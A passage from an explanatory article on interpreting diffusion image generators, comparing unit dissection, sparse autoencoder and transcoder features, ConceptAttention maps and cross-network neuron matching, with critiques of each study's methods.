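Here t ranges from 0 for the clean photograph to 1 for pure noise. If x is 0.8, n is −0.4 and t is 0.5, the noisy value is 0.2. If the network predicts the noise correctly, the program can recover the photograph's value, because (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4) ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

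When t is close to 1, many photographs could have produced the same noisy image, so the best prediction is an average of them all, which looks blurry. To generate a new image, the program therefore removes the noise gradually. It starts from pure noise, and at each step it removes part of the predicted noise and feeds the result back into the network, until t reaches 0, for example after 50 steps.

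This affects dissection in four ways:

- A unit has a new feature map at every step. Many models also run the network twice per step, once with the user's text prompt and once with an empty one, and exaggerate the difference between the two predictions. With 50 steps, one unit then has 100 maps for one image.
- At early steps there is no recognisable image to segment. Researchers can use the mask from the finished image instead, but an overlap then means that the unit's activity predicts where the object will end up. This is true of a GAN's units too, but in a diffusion model dozens of further passes can intervene.
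- Many diffusion models learn from photographs with captions. If a unit in such a model matches dogs, the word "dog" in the captions may explain why. This isn't comparable to a church generator that never received the word "tree".
- Many recent models are transformers, which divide the image into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers, called a token. Taking the same entry from every patch's token and arranging the values on a grid gives a map like a convolutional unit's. The tokens for the prompt's words have no position in the image, so their entries have no such map.

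### Labelling the features of a sparse autoencoder

*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) adapted the comparison to Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text-guided model, and scored learned directions instead of single units. The model's network is a U-Net, which processes the image on increasingly coarse grids and then on increasingly fine ones. Skip connections carry information directly from the first half to the second.

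They studied one block just before the coarsest grid, one on it and one just after it, at the start, middle and end of the denoising. Each block adds a list of 1,280 numbers at every position. If x is this list, a sparse autoencoder rewrites it in two steps:

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc × (x − b)))

reconstruction of x = W_dec × z + b

The list z has 5,120 entries, called features. TopK keeps the largest 10 or 20 of them and sets the rest to zero. Each feature has its own direction, a column of W_dec, and the reconstruction adds up the directions of the active features. Training adjusts both tables of weights and the constants b to make the reconstruction as close to x as possible. A feature's values across all positions form its map.

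With 20 active features, the autoencoders for text-guided activations captured between 45% and 65% of the variance, so the features that Tinaz and colleagues labelled leave at least a third of the variance in each block unexplained. Each block and step also had its own autoencoder, so feature 100 at the first step has no direct connection with feature 100 at the last.

To label the features, they generated images from 40,000 new prompts. One network listed the objects in each finished image, a second located them, and a third outlined them. A feature received an object's name if its mask had an IoU above 0.5 with the object's mask. Most of the procedure has a direct counterpart in the GAN studies:

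| Step | *GAN Dissection* | Tinaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random latent vector | Noise and a text prompt |
| What gets a label | Single unit | Autoencoder feature |
| Maps per image | One | One for each step studied |
| Source of concept masks | Segmentation network with a fixed list | Three networks with an open vocabulary |
| Activation threshold | Most informative for each concept | 0.1, after scaling the map to 0–1 |
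| Score cut-off | IoU above 0.05 and pixel accuracy above 0.75 | IoU above 0.5 |
| Labels | At most one | A list of objects |
| Causal test | Setting units to zero or a fixed value | Adding or subtracting feature directions |

Masks are still compared by IoU, and finished images still supply the concept masks. The higher IoU cut-off doesn't by itself show that the features match concepts better than a GAN's units do. A feature is exactly zero wherever it isn't among the top 10 or 20 features, so a low threshold can capture all of its activity. The fixed threshold of the 2020 study, by contrast, makes an IoU of 0.5 impossible for any object covering more than 2% of pixels.

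In describing the labelling, Tinaz and colleagues don't say whether they pooled the pixels of many images before calculating the IoU. If they compared the masks image by image, a feature could get a label from a few chance overlaps.

### Predicting the layout from the first step

Tinaz and colleagues then tested whether the labelled features predict where objects will appear. They represented each feature by averaging the word vectors of its labels. A word vector is a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. They used the most active features at each position to assign it a vector, then compared that vector with the one for a noun from the prompt, such as "church". The positions with high similarity formed the predicted mask.

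Features from the middle block at the first step predicted the final masks with a mean IoU of about 0.26 across 5,000 new prompts. These features come from halfway through the first pass, before the model has removed any noise and while its estimate of the finished image still shows nothing recognisable. The scores rose until about the middle of the denoising process and then levelled off.

The score of 0.26 is hard to judge because the main text reports no control for position, such as swapping masks between images. Tinaz and colleagues did find some features that were active in fixed corners or along the edges whatever the image showed.

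The block after the middle one gave the best predictions. The middle block gave the worst, probably because it has an 8×8 grid and the other two have 16×16 grids. Grid size can't explain why the block after the middle one did better than the block before it. Activations from the pass with the prompt gave better predictions than those from the pass with an empty prompt.

The levelling-off may partly result from the automatic labels used to score the predicted masks. Tinaz and colleagues write that their predicted masks at the last step were often more accurate than these labels. In one example, the predicted mask for "church" leaves out the doors and windows, apparently because more specific features now cover those areas. This omission counts as an error when the prediction is compared with a mask of the whole church.

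### Changing features at different steps

To test whether the features affect the image, Tinaz and colleagues tried to confine each of ten objects to one quarter of the image. They added the directions of the object's features inside that quarter and subtracted them elsewhere, then used a segmentation network to locate the object's centre. In a second test, they added a style feature, such as one for cartoons, at every position. They counted this as a success if the image became more similar to the style's label according to CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.

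| Features changed | Object in the chosen quarter | Closer to the chosen style | Average gain in style similarity | Visible difference from the original (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| In the middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| At the end | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

An object placed at random would land in the right quarter 25% of the time, so the early result is good evidence that the features help determine the layout. The style test is weaker because it counts any gain, however small, as a success. The middle stage differs from the other two more clearly in average gain than in success rate.

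Tinaz and colleagues also used changes of different strengths at each stage. In the layout test, the strength was 4,000 at the start, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. This difference could explain some of the drop from 80% to 35%. A stronger change in the middle might not have worked, though, since a strength of 400 already distorted the images without moving the objects. Tinaz and colleagues suggest that the early changes had to be so strong because information can bypass the network's middle block through the skip connections.

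### Asking where a word is

Dissection starts with a unit and searches for its concept. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with a word, such as "dragon", and maps where it belongs in the image. It uses FLUX.1 schnell, a diffusion transformer that processes text and image tokens together through attention, in which each token draws information from the others.

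Their method adds an extra token for each requested word and processes it with the weights the model uses for the prompt. The extra tokens attend to the image and to each other, but the image and prompt tokens don't attend to them, so the picture doesn't change. In each layer, the method takes the dot product of the attention output for a word and the output for each image patch. Patches with a high dot product form the word's map.

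This sum runs over all the entries of a token, so it reads a direction instead of a unit. The direction also changes from image to image, because the word's token has drawn information from the picture. The method needs no further training, and Helbling and colleagues tested it on photographs by adding noise to them and passing them through the model. A medium amount of noise gave better maps than very little. The table compares its mean IoU with the human outlines, in per cent, with the results of four other methods:

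| Method | ImageNet-Segmentation | PascalVOC, one class per image | PascalVOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |
| FLUX's ordinary attention between text and image | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| The same kind of map in Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| TextSpan, which locates words using CLIP | 54.5 | 56.2 | 38.1 |
| Attention in DINO, a network trained without labels | 69.4 | 64.3 | – |

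These scores show that the model's activations contain detailed information about where objects are. The method doesn't examine single units, so the scores can't show whether any unit represents a dog. In the tests with one class per image, Helbling and colleagues also supplied the class to look for. Dissection chooses from hundreds of concepts, so the scores of the two methods aren't comparable.

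Starting from words lets one ask where a concept appears even when no single unit matches it, but someone has to think of the right word. Researchers found the living-room generator's letterbox unit by examining every unit in a layer, which someone requesting maps for "sofa" and "window" would have missed.

### Features that work without overlapping

A map can also miss a feature's function, as Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, show for the same FLUX model. They trained transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a sublayer's output from its input. This makes it possible to trace how features in one layer affect features in the next. For one image and step, they hold the attention pattern fixed, which makes the remaining calculation linear. A feature's value before its activation function is then a constant plus a sum of contributions:

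contribution = activation of the earlier feature × its effective weight on the later one

Mazur and colleagues traced 20 image features through the model's four steps. On average, sources in the text tokens accounted for 89.9% of the influence at the first step and 5.4% at the last. Using a group of text features for "cat" to suppress the cat during the first two steps removed it from 72.2% of the images, while doing so during the last two steps never removed it. These findings agree with the layout results for Stable Diffusion, although the model and method differ.

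Some of the influential features aren't active on the words for the object they affect. For a baseball bat, the tracing led from features active on "baseball bat" to others active on words such as "glove" and "batter". Mazur and colleagues reversed each group in 48 images. Reversing the "glove" and "batter" group usually left a plain stick, while reversing the "baseball bat" group more often replaced or removed the object. Dissection couldn't have scored these features because they are all in the text tokens, which have no position in the image.

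Another feature was active on the word "dog" and had negative effects on cat features. A label based on its activity would be "dog", but part of its function is apparently to suppress cats in pictures of dogs. Reversing it alone never produced a cat in 36 attempts, and reversing the dog features alone produced one. Reversing both, with weaker changes to each, turned the dog into a cat 13 times. Because the strength of the changes also differed, this result is suggestive but doesn't isolate the effect of combining them.

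Mazur and colleagues also compared features chosen by tracing with features chosen by activity. They tried to correct images in which objects such as stop signs came out red when the prompt asked for another colour. Each method added three features to the same starting feature:

| Choice of the three extra features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing their influence | 82.1% | 13.8% |
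| Activity that coincides with the starting feature's | 76.7% | 21.7% |

The difference in colour was not statistically significant. Choosing features by activity alone was therefore nearly as good for finding those that change the colour, but the features chosen this way damaged the object more often.

These interventions are far stronger than setting a feature to zero. In the animal tests, Mazur and colleagues multiplied activations by −20 to −60, which the model would never do by itself. The attempts with one group failed, which is some reassurance that strength alone doesn't produce a cat. The tracing is also incomplete. For image features, identified features accounted for 46% of the influence, and errors and omitted features for another 30%.

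### Matching units with another network

One can also compare a generator with another network instead of human labels. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) looks for units in different networks that are active in the same places on the same images. The study used five networks that take images as input. One learned from class labels, one from captions and three without labels. The generators were BigGAN, StyleGAN-XL and versions of StyleGAN2 trained on cats or horses.

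The procedure is:

1. Generate 1,600 images and save the feature maps of all the generator's units.
2. Pass the images through another network and save its maps too.
3. For every pair of units, enlarge the smaller map to the size of the larger one and calculate the correlation over all images and positions.
4. Keep a pair only if each unit is among the other's five closest matches.
5. Repeat steps 2–4 with the other networks, and keep the generator units that have a match in all of them.
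6. Group generator units that match each other, since several may follow the same thing.

If a and b are the two units' values at a position, the correlation is:

average of (a − mean of a) × (b − mean of b) ÷ (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of b)

It is 1 if the two maps rise and fall exactly together, even if one has much larger values. Step 4 removes one-sided matches. Suppose it kept only each unit's single closest match, and the correlations were:

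| | Classifier unit 1 | Classifier unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator unit A | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Generator unit B | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Unit A and unit 1 are each other's closest match, so the pair is kept. Unit B's closest match is also unit 1, but unit 1 is closer to A, so B is left unpaired despite its correlation of 0.7 with unit 1.

The method typically found around 50 shared concepts for each combination of generator and training images. These included parts such as noses and hands, as well as outlines, shading and the colour red. The researchers name the concepts only after the method has found them, by looking at examples, so the method doesn't depend on a list of concepts chosen in advance.

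The same procedure failed on diffusion models. *Rosetta Neurons* speculates that the noisy image going into each step determines the result more than any single unit does, so the units would edit an image instead of creating it. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

### Shared units in larger networks

A later study, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026), did find shared units in diffusion models that generate an image in a single step. It compared diffusion transformers with three families of image-recognition networks (OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio) on 50,000 generated images, and accepted only pairs in which each unit was the other's closest match.

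A one-step model has one set of maps and no half-finished images, which fits the earlier explanation for the failure. But the 2026 study also used different networks and about 30 times as many images, so it doesn't show which change mattered.

The number of shared units grew more slowly than the networks did:

number of shared units = c × (number of units)^α

The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7, and c is a constant that depends on the pair of families. With an exponent of 0.6, doubling the number of units gives 1.5 times as many shared units, so their share of the network falls by about a quarter. The vision networks ranged from roughly 40,000 to 600,000 units. DINOv3, a later version of DINOv2, showed no clear trend, which Dravid and colleagues attribute to extra constraints in its training.

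They explain the slow growth by competition for units. In their model, a network has more features to represent than it has units. The most important features get a unit largely to themselves, and the rest share units in ways that differ between networks. If a feature's importance falls with its rank r as 1/r^β, the number of features with their own unit grows as N^(1/β), where N is the number of units. The measured exponents would correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. The model predicts that shared units become more specific in larger networks, while the others do not.

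To test this, Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each unit and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. The share of "yes" answers rose with network size for shared units and fell for the others, including in the diffusion models. However, the top 20 of 50,000 images cover only a unit's strongest responses. In a separate check, GPT-5.4 predicted which new images would activate a unit with 79% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

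Untrained networks produced very few matches. Trained networks produced only 20 to 100 when Dravid and colleagues shuffled one network's activations before calculating the correlations. But the shuffling mixed up positions as well as images. Two units that are both more active at the top of every picture would lose their correlation in this test, so it doesn't rule out matches based on position alone.

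### Agreement with people and agreement between networks

If separately trained networks have units with similar maps, the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. A comparison with human labels can't show this, because it examines one network at a time. Matching units between networks also works for concepts that the label vocabulary leaves out. If a classifier had a unit for letterbox bars, the living-room generator's unit could match it even if no one had labelled the bars.

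But units in two networks can match on something that isn't in the image. In one example from *Rosetta Neurons*, a StyleGAN-XL unit and a DINO unit are both active where a dog's tongue would normally be, although the tongue isn't visible. Both networks learned from ImageNet, so they may have picked up the same association between dogs' faces and tongues. A person outlining tongues would mark nothing in that image, so either unit's overlap with the human label would be zero.

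A segmentation network might miss the error, since the surroundings can mislead it too. Dissecting a generator with such a network is partly a comparison between two networks, although one learned its categories from human labels.

A match with a human label also indicates what a unit follows, such as hats or the colour red. A high correlation between two units doesn't indicate this, and both could be equally hard to describe. Neither kind of agreement shows that a unit affects the image.

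None of these five studies reports using IoU to compare a diffusion model's raw channels with concept masks, though other studies may. The five therefore provide no equivalent to the counts of matched units in the Progressive GAN. The 2026 study comes closest because it examines single units, but it compares them with units in other networks.

Such a test would need few new methods. For the Stable Diffusion blocks above, one could score all 1,280 channels at each chosen step against masks of the finished images, then score the autoencoder's features against the same masks with the same thresholds. This would show how much of the match depends on the autoencoder. Repeating the test with a diffusion model trained only on church images without captions would remove the influence of text and allow a closer comparison with the church GAN.
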